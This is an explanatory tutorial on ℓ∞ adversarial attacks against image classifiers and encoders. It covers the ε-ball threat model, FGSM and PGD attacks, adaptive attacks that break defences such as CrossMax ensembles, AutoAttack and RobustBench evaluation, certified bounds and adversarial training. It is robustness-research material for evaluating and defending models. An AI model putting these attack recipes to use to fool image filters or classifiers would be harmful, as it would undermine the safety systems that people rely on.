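# ℓ∞ adversarial attacks on images: the ε-ball threat model with class labels and with contrastive losses

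## What is the ℓ∞ ball around an image, and what can an attacker do inside it?

An ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") adversarial attack makes an image-recognition model fail by changing the image slightly. The attacker may change every pixel value by up to a fixed amount, called the *budget* and written ε (epsilon). A common budget is 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. The set of all images within the budget is the *ε-ball* around the original, and the attacker searches this set for an image that the model gets wrong.

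The subject dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists several motives for the research that followed. One is security, since somebody may profit from getting an obscene picture past a filter. Another is testing. A fault that occurs once in a billion cases has just under a 0.1% chance of turning up in a million random trials, but a search for the worst case may find it directly. The attacks also expose a wide gap between machine and human vision, because models that match people on ordinary images can drop to chance accuracy on altered ones.

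Most of these attacks are on classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Some are on encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector of numbers, and the attacker tries to move that vector. The ball of permitted images is the same in both cases.

### Images, classifiers and losses

What a network receives is an array of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write a greyscale image of h × w pixels as hw numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (full intensity). A colour image has 3hw numbers, because each pixel needs one for red, one for green and one for blue. These numbers are the *pixel values*, and d stands for how many there are. Three datasets recur in the literature:

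- MNIST consists of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 and greyscale, so d = 784.
- CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, 32 × 32, so d = 3,072.
- ImageNet consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. At the common input size of 224 × 224, d = 150,528.

A classifier turns the array x into one probability per class, and its answer C(x) is the class with the highest probability. A *loss* L measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. It is about 0.01 if that probability is 0.99, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. If the attack works, the changed image is an *adversarial example*, which is an input deliberately changed, within set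 limits, so that the model handles it wrongly.

### The definition

The limits, for an ℓ∞ attack, are these:

B(x, ε) = { x′ ∈ [0,1]^d : max_i |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε }

Here x is the original image, x′ is a candidate replacement, and i indexes the d pixel values. The difference δ = x′ − x is the *perturbation*. Its ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value of its entries and must be at most ε.

The largest entry is within ε exactly when every entry is, so the formula sets d separate conditions, one per pixel value. Changing one value by the full ε leaves the full ε available for every other value. Papers often describe the limit as a change of at most ε per "pixel", which is slightly imprecise for colour images because each of the three colour values has its own allowance. At ε = 8/255, for example, a mid-grey pixel (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) can become (0.53, 0.47, 0.53), a faint magenta.

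The condition x′ ∈ [0,1]^d restricts the ball to valid pixel values, from black at 0 to full intensity at 1. With a budget of 0.031, a pixel value of 0.02 can rise to 0.051 but fall only to 0, because pixel values can't be negative. In general, pixel i can take any value from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε). Carlini and Wagner call this condition a *box constraint*, a term from optimisation. Other papers leave it out of the formula and write only ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

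The ball includes the original image, so the attacker may leave the image unchanged. A model's accuracy under attack therefore cannot exceed its accuracy on the unaltered images.

### What 8-bit files leave over

Most image files store a pixel value in 8 bits, as a whole number k from 0 to 255, and the network receives k/255. One step on this scale is 1/255, or about 0.0039, which is why so many budgets are fractions of 255. At ε = 8/255, a stored value of 100 can become any of the 17 whole numbers from 92 to 108. Values near 0 or 255 have fewer options. For example, a stored 3 has 12 (0 to 11) and a stored 0 has nine (0 to 8).

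Rounding ε from 8/255 to 0.03 reduces the budget from 8 steps to 7.65, so a stored value can move by at most 7 steps, which leaves 15 options.

Even for a small CIFAR-10 image, 17 choices for each of 3,072 values make roughly 10^3,780 images, too many to check one by one. Carlini and colleagues write that one can define the worst case exactly and compute it in principle but has to approximate it in practice, which is why robustness is so much harder to measure than ordinary accuracy.

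Attack algorithms mostly ignore the whole-number restriction while they search. Carlini and Wagner treat pixel values as continuous and round at the end. They report that for changes as large as ε = 0.1, rounding rarely affects the outcome. Their own attacks make much smaller changes, so rounding can make them fail. When it did, they repaired the image by adjusting one value at a time. In their most extreme example, they made the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 give wrong answers by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a single step on the 255 scale.

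### What the ball fixes and what it leaves open

A *threat model* specifies what the attacker may change, what they know and what they want. Carlini and colleagues call these capabilities, knowledge and goals. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the same three headings, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks in nearly the same terms. The ball defines only what the attacker may change.

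The ball B(x, ε) doesn't specify the attacker's goal, so untargeted and targeted attacks can both search it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* writes the goal of an untargeted attack as C(x′) ≠ y, any wrong answer, and the goal of a targeted attack as C(x′) = y*, one particular wrong answer. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so at a given ε the targeted attack is never easier. The formula for B(x, ε) also contains no label, so an attacker can use the same ball without labels, for instance by trying to give a photograph of a dog the same encoder vector as a photograph of a truck.

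The ε-ball also leaves open what the attacker knows about the model. A *white-box* attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. A *black-box* attacker may only be able to submit images and see the model's answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the white-box case, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. A model that withstands every possible white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not follow. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box evaluation has become the most common kind in this literature.

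That paper also counts computing effort as part of an attacker's capability, but the definition of the ball places no limit on it. Under a strict reading, a model is robust at x only if no image in B(x, ε) fools it, including images that no known algorithm would find.

Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the image with a different one. Critics must also keep to the stated threat model. If a defence claims to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful ℓ∞ attack outside that limit is interesting but doesn't refute the claim. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, adds that success rates from different threat models are not comparable. A 90% success rate means little without the norm, the ε, the attacker's goal and the attacker's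 access to the model.

### Pixel space

The ball is defined by distance in *pixel space*, where each pixel value is one coordinate. This assumes an attacker who edits the pixel values in the image file after the photo is taken. Carlini and colleagues note that papers often make this assumption without stating it. Many other ways of altering a picture do not fit this assumption.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes an image generator G as a map from a short vector of random numbers z, the latent code, to a complete image G(z). An attacker could change z instead of the pixels. A small change to z might close the eyes in a portrait, which would change the pixel values around them by far more than 8/255. The new portrait would be near the old one in latent space but outside the old one's ℓ∞ ball in pixel space. Conversely, G can produce almost none of the images in that ball,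 because z has far fewer entries than the image has pixel values.

An attacker who moves the camera shifts every edge in the scene across the pixel grid, which can turn a black pixel white, a change of 1. Szegedy and colleagues observed that views of one object from different angles lie relatively far apart in pixel space, although they share a label. An attacker who prints a sign or a sticker controls the ink, but the pixel values that reach the model also depend on the paper, the light, the distance and the lens. Carlini and Wagner cite evidence that some adversarial images still work after someone has photographed them, but ε does not limit how much photographing an image changes its pixel values.

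### Where the definition came from

The original formulation had no budget. Szegedy and colleagues took an image x and a wrong label l and asked for the smallest change r that would produce that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0,1]^d

The earlier formulation already limited pixel values to between 0 and 1, but it measured change in the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance. It sought the smallest change that would make the classifier assign label l. Because the condition on the label is hard to handle directly, the attack minimised a weighted sum of the squared distance and the loss for label l, and searched for a suitable weight.

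Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reversed the problem by fixing the size of the change in advance and looking for the most damaging change of that size. They also replaced the ℓ2 norm with the largest change to any single entry, and based this choice on how images are stored. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so it would make no sense for a classifier to react to a perturbation whose every entry is smaller than that. This condition applies to each entry separately, which makes it an ℓ∞ condition. They called the resulting region the "max norm box".

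The argument works for budgets below a single step, but not for 8/255, which is eight steps, a change the sensor can easily detect. Larger budgets need another justification. Goodfellow and colleagues went up to 0.25 on MNIST because each pixel there means either ink or no ink and people can still read the digits.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then separated the set of permitted changes from any particular way of searching it. They write S for the "set of allowed perturbations" and θ for the model's weights, and state the aim of robust training as

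min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change with the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep even that loss low. If the inner maximum is small at an image, no permitted change can fool the model there, whatever method the attacker uses. Mądry and colleagues used the ℓ∞ ball for S in their experiments and described it as one natural choice that better notions of visual similarity might replace. The definition has hardly changed since. Zhao's 2026 textbook version still uses a norm and a radius, and Zhao notes that both are part of the specification.

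Carlini and colleagues give two standard measures of robustness: the smallest change that succeeds, which Szegedy asked about, and the newer measure, the worst loss within a budget. The ball around x contains no adversarial example exactly when the smallest successful change is larger than ε.

### A cube with very distant corners

"Ball" is the mathematician's word for all points within a given distance, whatever shape they make. Leaving aside the cut at 0 and 1, the ℓ∞ ball for two pixel values is a square with side 2ε. For three it is a cube, and for d it is a d-dimensional cube with x at the centre. It has 2^d corners. At a corner every pixel value has moved by exactly ε, some up and some down, and Pythagoras gives the straight-line distance from x to any of them:

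‖δ‖₂ = √(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d

| Images | d | ε | Distance to a corner, ε√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

The ImageNet budget in the table is half the CIFAR-10 budget, but the corners of its ball are three and a half times as far from the image in ℓ2 distance because ImageNet images have more pixel values. If ε is at most 0.5, clipping to [0, 1] does not reduce the distance to the farthest point, because every pixel value can still move by the full ε in at least one direction.

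Few images in such a cube are near its centre, either. If we pick images at random from the CIFAR-10 ball, nearly all of them lie within a few per cent of the typical Euclidean distance from the centre, which is about ε√(d/3), or 1.00.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed how much an attacker can gain by moving to a corner of the ball. In a simple linear model, the score is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each value that has a negative weight by ε. Every change pushes the score the same way, so if the weights have average size m, the score moves by εmd. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that is about 96m. If the signs were random, the changes would mostly cancel out, and with weights of equal size the score would typically move by only εm√d, about 1.74m, which is 55 times less. For fixed ε and m, the shift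 the attacker can cause grows in proportion to the number of pixel values.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports this attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, moving each image to the worst corner of its ball raised the error rate to 99%. With a linear model, an attacker can compute the worst image in the ball directly from the weights. Deep networks are not linear, and the worst image need not be at a corner, so attackers search for it with gradient methods such as FGSM (one step along the sign of the loss gradient) and PGD (many small steps).

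### Balls that limit the total change

The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest absolute change, while the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit, a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, attacked CIFAR-10 models under all three norms, at the radii in the table below. The other columns are calculated, and the last one assumes a linear score in which every weight equals 1.

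| Ball | Radius | Largest change to one pixel value | Change per value if all 3,072 change equally | Largest shift of the linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 92 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.009 | 28 |
| ℓ1 | 12 | 1 | 0.004 | 12 |

At these radii, an ℓ1 attacker can turn at most four black pixels (twelve colour values) completely white, or spread the change over the whole image and shift each value by about one 8-bit step. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every colour value at once, but each by at most 0.03. The ℓ∞ ball is therefore the most dangerous of the three for a score that depends equally on all colour values. For a score that depends on a single value, the order reverses, because the largest possible shift is 0.03 in the ℓ∞ ball, 0.5 in the ℓ2 ball and 1 in the ℓ1 ball.

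None of these balls contains another, and a network that is robust in one may have little robustness in another. Maini and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST network, meaning that they trained it on the worst images an attack could find in the ℓ∞ ball. The network classified 90.3% of test images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks at 0.3, but only 13.6% under ℓ2 attacks at 2.0 and 4.2% under ℓ1 attacks at 10. A network trained in the ℓ2 ball scored 69.2% under ℓ2 attacks and 0.4% under ℓ∞ attacks. They also found that some first-layer filters in adversarially trained MNIST networks act as thresholds on pixel values, and that the presence of these filters correlated with weakness against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. This makes sense because MNIST images are nearly binary, so a threshold can undo any change of 0.3 but not a change from black to white. The differences were smaller on CIFAR-10, where their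 ℓ∞-trained network scored 50.7% under ℓ∞ attacks, 57.3% under ℓ2 and 16.0% under ℓ1.

Some attackers go further than ℓ1 and limit only the number of pixels they change, not the size of each change. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) points out that the individual changes in such sparse attacks are typically large, which may make the attack noticeable. An ℓ∞ attack instead makes small changes across the whole image.

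### What the definition assumes

Counting any prediction other than x's label as an error assumes that every image in the ball has the same true class as x. Carlini and colleagues explicitly assume that small changes under the chosen distance do not alter the true class. For attacks without labels, the equivalent assumption is that every image in B(x, ε) still shows what x shows. The definition of the ball does not guarantee either assumption, and Carlini and Wagner remark that no distance of this kind perfectly measures what people see as similar.

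The assumption fails for large enough budgets. At ε = 0.5, the ball around every image contains the same uniform grey rectangle, because no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. The assumption can also fail at much smaller budgets. If two images with different labels differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value, their balls overlap, and no classifier can be right everywhere in both.

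## How are attacks found and used when every image has a label?

An attacker who knows an image's correct label y can use the classifier's loss as a guide and look for the image in the ball where that loss is highest:

max over x + δ ∈ B(x, ε) of L(f(x + δ), y)

Here f is the network, and L is usually cross-entropy. This is the untargeted attack. A targeted attacker looks instead for the image with the lowest loss for the chosen wrong class y*:

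min over x + δ ∈ B(x, ε) of L(f(x + δ), y*)

Both searches use gradients. Training software computes how fast the loss changes with each weight. Extending the same computation back to the image gives the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL. This gradient has one number for each pixel value, and the number's sign shows whether raising that value raises or lowers the loss.

### The exact answer for a linear score

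Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier by moving every pixel value by the full ε. To see why no other image in the ball does more damage, take a score s(x) = w·x + b, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" when the score is positive, and x is a cat. A perturbation δ changes the score by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d

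The ball sets a separate limit on each entry of δ, so the attacker can minimise each term on its own. The term w_iδ_i is lowest when δ_i has size ε and the opposite sign to w_i, and its value is then −ε|w_i|. Adding up the terms gives the largest possible drop:

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁

The attacker lowers the score the most with δ = −ε sign(w), a corner of the ball. The signs of the weights determine which corner, and their sizes determine how much the score falls.

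This example uses an "image" of three pixel values, x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.98), with w = (2, −1, −0.5), b = −0.02 and ε = 0.03. The original score is 1.00 − 0.40 − 0.49 − 0.02 = 0.09, so the classifier correctly labels it "cat".

| Weight | Original value | Step | New value | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.03 | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| −1 | 0.40 | +0.03 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| −0.5 | 0.98 | +0.03 | 1.00 (clipped from 1.01) | −0.01 |

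The score falls by 0.10, from 0.09 to −0.01, and the predicted label changes. If pixel values were not capped at 1, the score would have fallen by ε‖w‖₁ = 0.03 × 3.5 = 0.105.

At ε = 0.02, the same attack lowers the score by only 0.07, to 0.02, and the classifier is still correct. No image in this smaller ball can lower the score further, so the attack's failure proves that the ball contains no adversarial example. A failed attack on a deep network does not prove that none exists.

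### FGSM: one step

Close to x, even a deep network is roughly linear. If g is the gradient ∇ₓL at x, then

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g·δ

The gradient now plays the part of the weights. The attacker wants the loss to go up, so the best corner is +ε sign(g), and this gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = clip(x + ε sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)))

The clip function limits every value to the range from 0 to 1. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which is often enough against an undefended model. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to 99.2% accuracy in the ordinary way, and FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%.

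FGSM depends on the linear approximation holding all the way to the corner. If a pixel value is stored as 100 and the budget is 8 steps on the 255 scale, the loss might rise until the value reaches 103 and then fall, but FGSM still moves it to 108. The best direction for one pixel value can also depend on how the others have moved, which a single gradient taken at x doesn't capture.

### PGD: many steps

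Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, it goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball, by adding to each pixel value a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
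4. Project back onto the ball: if a value has moved more than ε from its original, set it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1, and go back to stage 2.

Projection is simpler for the ℓ∞ ball than for some other shapes because the ball is a box, so stages 4 and 5 just cut each value back to its own interval. For the stored value of 100 used earlier, with ε = 8 and α = 2, the random start might give 105. If the gradient is positive, the value goes to 107 and then to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient at 108 is negative, perhaps because other pixels have changed, the value goes back to 106.

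The method is called "descent" even though the attacker raises the loss, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. A targeted attack instead takes steps that lower the loss for the target label y*.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 in a ball of radius 8/255, taking seven steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. On MNIST, they took 40 or 100 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. Because PGD starts at a random point, an attacker can use *restarts*, running it several times from different points and succeeding if any one run does.

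### Cross-entropy and margin losses

A network's last layer produces one score per class, called a *logit* and written z. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, but an attacker wants a wrong class to have the highest probability. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. For one image, the probabilities are (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), so the classifier is right and the cross-entropy is 0.92. For another, they are (0.45, 0.55, 0.00), so the classifier is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will prefer the first image, even though the classifier gets it right.

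A margin loss compares the logits directly:

M(x′) = (highest logit of any wrong class) − (logit of the correct class)

The margin loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Carlini and Wagner used a version that stops changing once the margin reaches a chosen size. Mądry and colleagues used this version in PGD and found little difference from cross-entropy. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy under 30 steps with the margin loss and 45.8% under 20 steps with cross-entropy.

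The choice between cross-entropy and the margin loss matters more when the logits are very large. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 doesn't change a network's answers, because the logits stay in the same order. But a gap of 0.2 between the top two logits becomes 200, and e⁻²⁰⁰ is too small for a 32-bit number. The computer rounds the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero, and PGD has no gradient sign to follow. The margin loss still works because its gradient is 1,000 times larger but points in the same direction. A defender could therefore stop a cross-entropy attack this way without making the network more robust.

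### How close does PGD get to the worst image?

A deep network's loss can have many separate peaks inside one ball, and PGD climbs whichever is near its starting point. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. They tested networks with ordinary training and with adversarial training.

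The peaks were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, which for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4. But for each image, the losses at these peaks were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients will find much higher peaks than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

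That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from ten images and a handful of networks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks in the loss could still exist. If PGD could reach such a peak only from one millionth of the ball, 100,000 random starts would miss it about 90% of the time. The test also measures how high the loss gets, and small differences matter when an image is close to being misclassified. Their adversarially trained MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against a single run of 40 steps but 90.4% against 20 restarts, so for almost three images in every hundred, the first run failed and a later one succeeded.

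Long runs and restarts take a lot of computation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual recommendation is at least 1,000 steps per image, and that PGD often ends up in a loop. This typically happens when the loss keeps rising towards a point just outside the ball, so the projected steps alternate between two points on the boundary, as the pixel value in the example could between 106 and 108.

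With a fixed step size and a network that has no randomness, each step depends only on the current image. If PGD returns to an earlier image, it will cycle through the same images forever. None of them fooled the network, so continuing won't produce a successful attack. Doldo and colleagues keep a short numerical fingerprint of every perturbation and stop when one recurs. They also stop as soon as the attack succeeds, which several popular attack libraries don't do.

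On 12 adversarially trained models, with a limit of 1,000 steps, this gave exactly the same robust accuracy as full-length PGD. For one large ImageNet model, a ConvNeXt-L, it cut the number of steps from 29.1 million to 2.7 million, and the accuracy was 58.15% both times. The reduction was about 90% for four of the five ImageNet models and 42% for the fifth. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, it was over 95% for two models and under 2% for the other two, where most runs hadn't begun to repeat by step 1,000. Successful attacks typically needed two or three steps.

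A loop proves that this run of PGD will never succeed. It doesn't prove that the ball is free of adversarial examples.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Running the model on the perturbed image shows whether an attack succeeded, but a failure may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was weak. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Doldo and colleagues point out, and the bound can be very loose.

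The most common reason is *gradient masking*, where the gradient at an image doesn't point usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples. The network with enormous logits is one case. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examines a more elaborate one. The defence, by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise, and lets several layers of the network vote on the class. A rule called CrossMax combines the votes and limits how much any single layer or class can dominate. The defence needs no adversarial training, and it seemed to work very well.

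Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a surface covered in spikes, so that a gradient at one point said little about the direction of the next peak. Most of the spikes came from the random noise. They then improved the attack in stages, on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks | 61.8% |
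| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, run on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over repeated random noise | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% |

The largest improvement came from attacking a simpler copy of the model, with an average in place of CrossMax. The copy gave useful gradients, and many of the images that fooled it also fooled the original. An attack designed around a particular defence in this way is called *adaptive*. Another version of the attack started with a ball of radius 3ε and shrank it to ε during the search, which is allowed because only the final image has to lie within the budget.

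None of these techniques was new. Zhang and colleagues write that breaking a defence now mainly requires applying known methods thoroughly, and that defences without a mathematical guarantee have generally failed, with the notable exception of those based on adversarial training.

One way to detect a weak attack is to retrain the last layer of the defended model so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then check whether the attack finds it. The attack used in one defence's original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time.

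Attack code can be wrong too. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's budget from the previous one's output, so the total change could be several times 8/255. They recommend saving the final images to disk and checking them with a separate program. Bugs can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) examined Sabre, a defence from a leading security conference that was claimed to be three times as robust as the state of the art. After Carlini corrected one line of the evaluation code, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

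### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If every researcher tests a defence with a home-made attack, the weakest attacks will produce the best-looking defences. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, is an attempt to fix this with a standard test that needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) with cross-entropy, untargeted. This is PGD with momentum and a step size that adapts during the search.
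- APGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio, targeted. It divides one difference between logits by another, so multiplying all the logits by 1,000 has no effect on it.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB-T), targeted, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help.

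An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The two targeted attacks try different wrong classes in turn, since the goal here is untargeted and any misclassification counts as success.

AutoAttack is the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. The paper *RobustBench* reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures from the original publications. The reductions varied widely. In late 2020, RobustBench's web page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed four published defences with less than 1.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, hardly better than an undefended network, whose accuracy fell from 94.78% to 0.00%. But the model listed under Mądry and colleagues' paper still had 44.04%, compared with the 45.8% published three years earlier. The two networks may not be identical, as their clean accuracies differ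 slightly. Even so, much stronger attacks had lowered the figure by less than two points, which fits their conjecture about PGD.

Plain PGD often comes close to AutoAttack on such models. Doldo and colleagues report that their PGD results were within 1% of RobustBench's for all but one ImageNet model, within 3% on CIFAR-10 and within 7% on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet exception is almost certainly MixedNUTS, which blends a robust classifier with a non-robust one. Its accuracy under PGD was 67.52%, while *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that no ImageNet model on the leaderboard exceeds 62.12% under AutoAttack.

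Doldo and colleagues also argue that PGD often beats APGD when both run with standard settings. One CIFAR-10 model had 69.35% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 62.02% under PGD. RobustBench lists its accuracy under the full AutoAttack as 59.53%, so either attack alone would have overstated the model's robustness.

AutoAttack was much too weak against the noisy, many-layered defence above, leaving accuracy at 61.8% when an adaptive attack cut it to about 11%. To reduce this problem, RobustBench restricts the kinds of model it accepts and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks on the models it lists. High accuracy under AutoAttack is good evidence that an ordinary, adversarially trained network is robust, but weak evidence for a defence that adds randomness or unusual operations.

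### Certified bounds

The other approach is to prove that no image in the ball changes the answer. For a linear score, as in the example with ε = 0.02, this only requires computing the largest possible drop and checking that the score stays positive. For a deep network, computing the largest drop exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers compute a bound that is easier to obtain and never underestimates the drop.

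The simplest bound comes from passing intervals through the network. It starts with the range of each pixel value and computes the range of each unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the score. If the lower end of the score's range is positive, the image is certified. But the ranges grow too wide. Suppose a pixel value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two hidden units both copy it, and the score is the first unit minus the second plus 0.1. The true score is always 0.1 because the copies cancel. The interval method treats the two units as independent, so its lower bound is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, and it can't certify the image.

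Another method, *randomised smoothing*, classifies many noisy copies of an image, for example 1,000, and takes a vote. A small change to the image barely changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. Zhang and colleagues describe this guarantee as probabilistic because it rests on a finite sample of noise. With the usual Gaussian noise, the guarantee covers an ℓ2 ball. That ball would need a radius of 1.74 to contain the whole ℓ∞ ball at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, because the corners of the ℓ∞ ball are that far from the original image.

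The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which can be too low, and accuracy under attack, which can be too high. Certification also takes a lot of computation, because it requires either solving a hard optimisation problem or running the network many times for each prediction. This is one reason why most published results still come from attacks.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses attacks to defend the network. It is the practical way to tackle Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem of finding the weights with the lowest worst-case loss. The defender takes a batch of labelled images, runs PGD on each against the current network, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Because the weights have changed, the defender computes new attacks for the next batch.

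The worst image changes with the weights, so it isn't obvious that training on it will lower the worst-case loss. For smooth functions, the defender can ignore this change because, by Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient taken at the worst image. Real networks don't meet the theorem's assumptions, since they aren't smooth and PGD finds the worst image only approximately. Mądry and colleagues still found that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

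The main drawback of training against PGD is that it is slow. With seven PGD steps per image, each update needs eight forward and backward passes instead of one. The network also has to be larger, because a boundary that separates whole boxes is more complicated than one that only separates points. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image. Their CIFAR-10 network was ten times wider than the standard one.

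These are the accuracies of their trained networks:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, same number of steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest version tried | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD images made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

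The MNIST network's high accuracy under attack holds only near the budget used in training, and it drops sharply soon after 0.3. On CIFAR-10, PGD still fools the network on nearly half of the images that it classifies correctly when they are unchanged. The network's accuracy on unchanged images is also below the 95.2% that the same wide network reached with ordinary training. A weaker attack can make the CIFAR-10 network seem almost immune. In the last row, where the attack images come from a copy with ordinary training, it keeps 86.0% accuracy.

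Training on FGSM images takes much less computation than training on PGD images, but Mądry and colleagues found that it fails when ε is large. FGSM produces such a narrow set of images that the network learns to recognise those particular images and gains no robustness to PGD. When ε is small, the loss is close to linear across the ball, so FGSM and PGD find similar images and training on FGSM images works.

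Later one-step methods have raised this limit. *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020) adds a random start to FGSM training. Its model reached 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, according to RobustBench, almost the same as Mądry and colleagues' model. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares the one-step method N-FGSM with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM nearly matched PGD training at the usual budget of 8/255 (22.68% against 23.78%) and at 16/255 (10.30% against 10.93%), but at 32/255 it collapsed to 0.00% while PGD training kept 4.13%.

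### TRADES

An image can count against robust accuracy in two ways. The classifier may get the original image wrong, or it may get the original right and some other image in the ball wrong. TRADES, a method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), gives each kind of error its own term in the training loss:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

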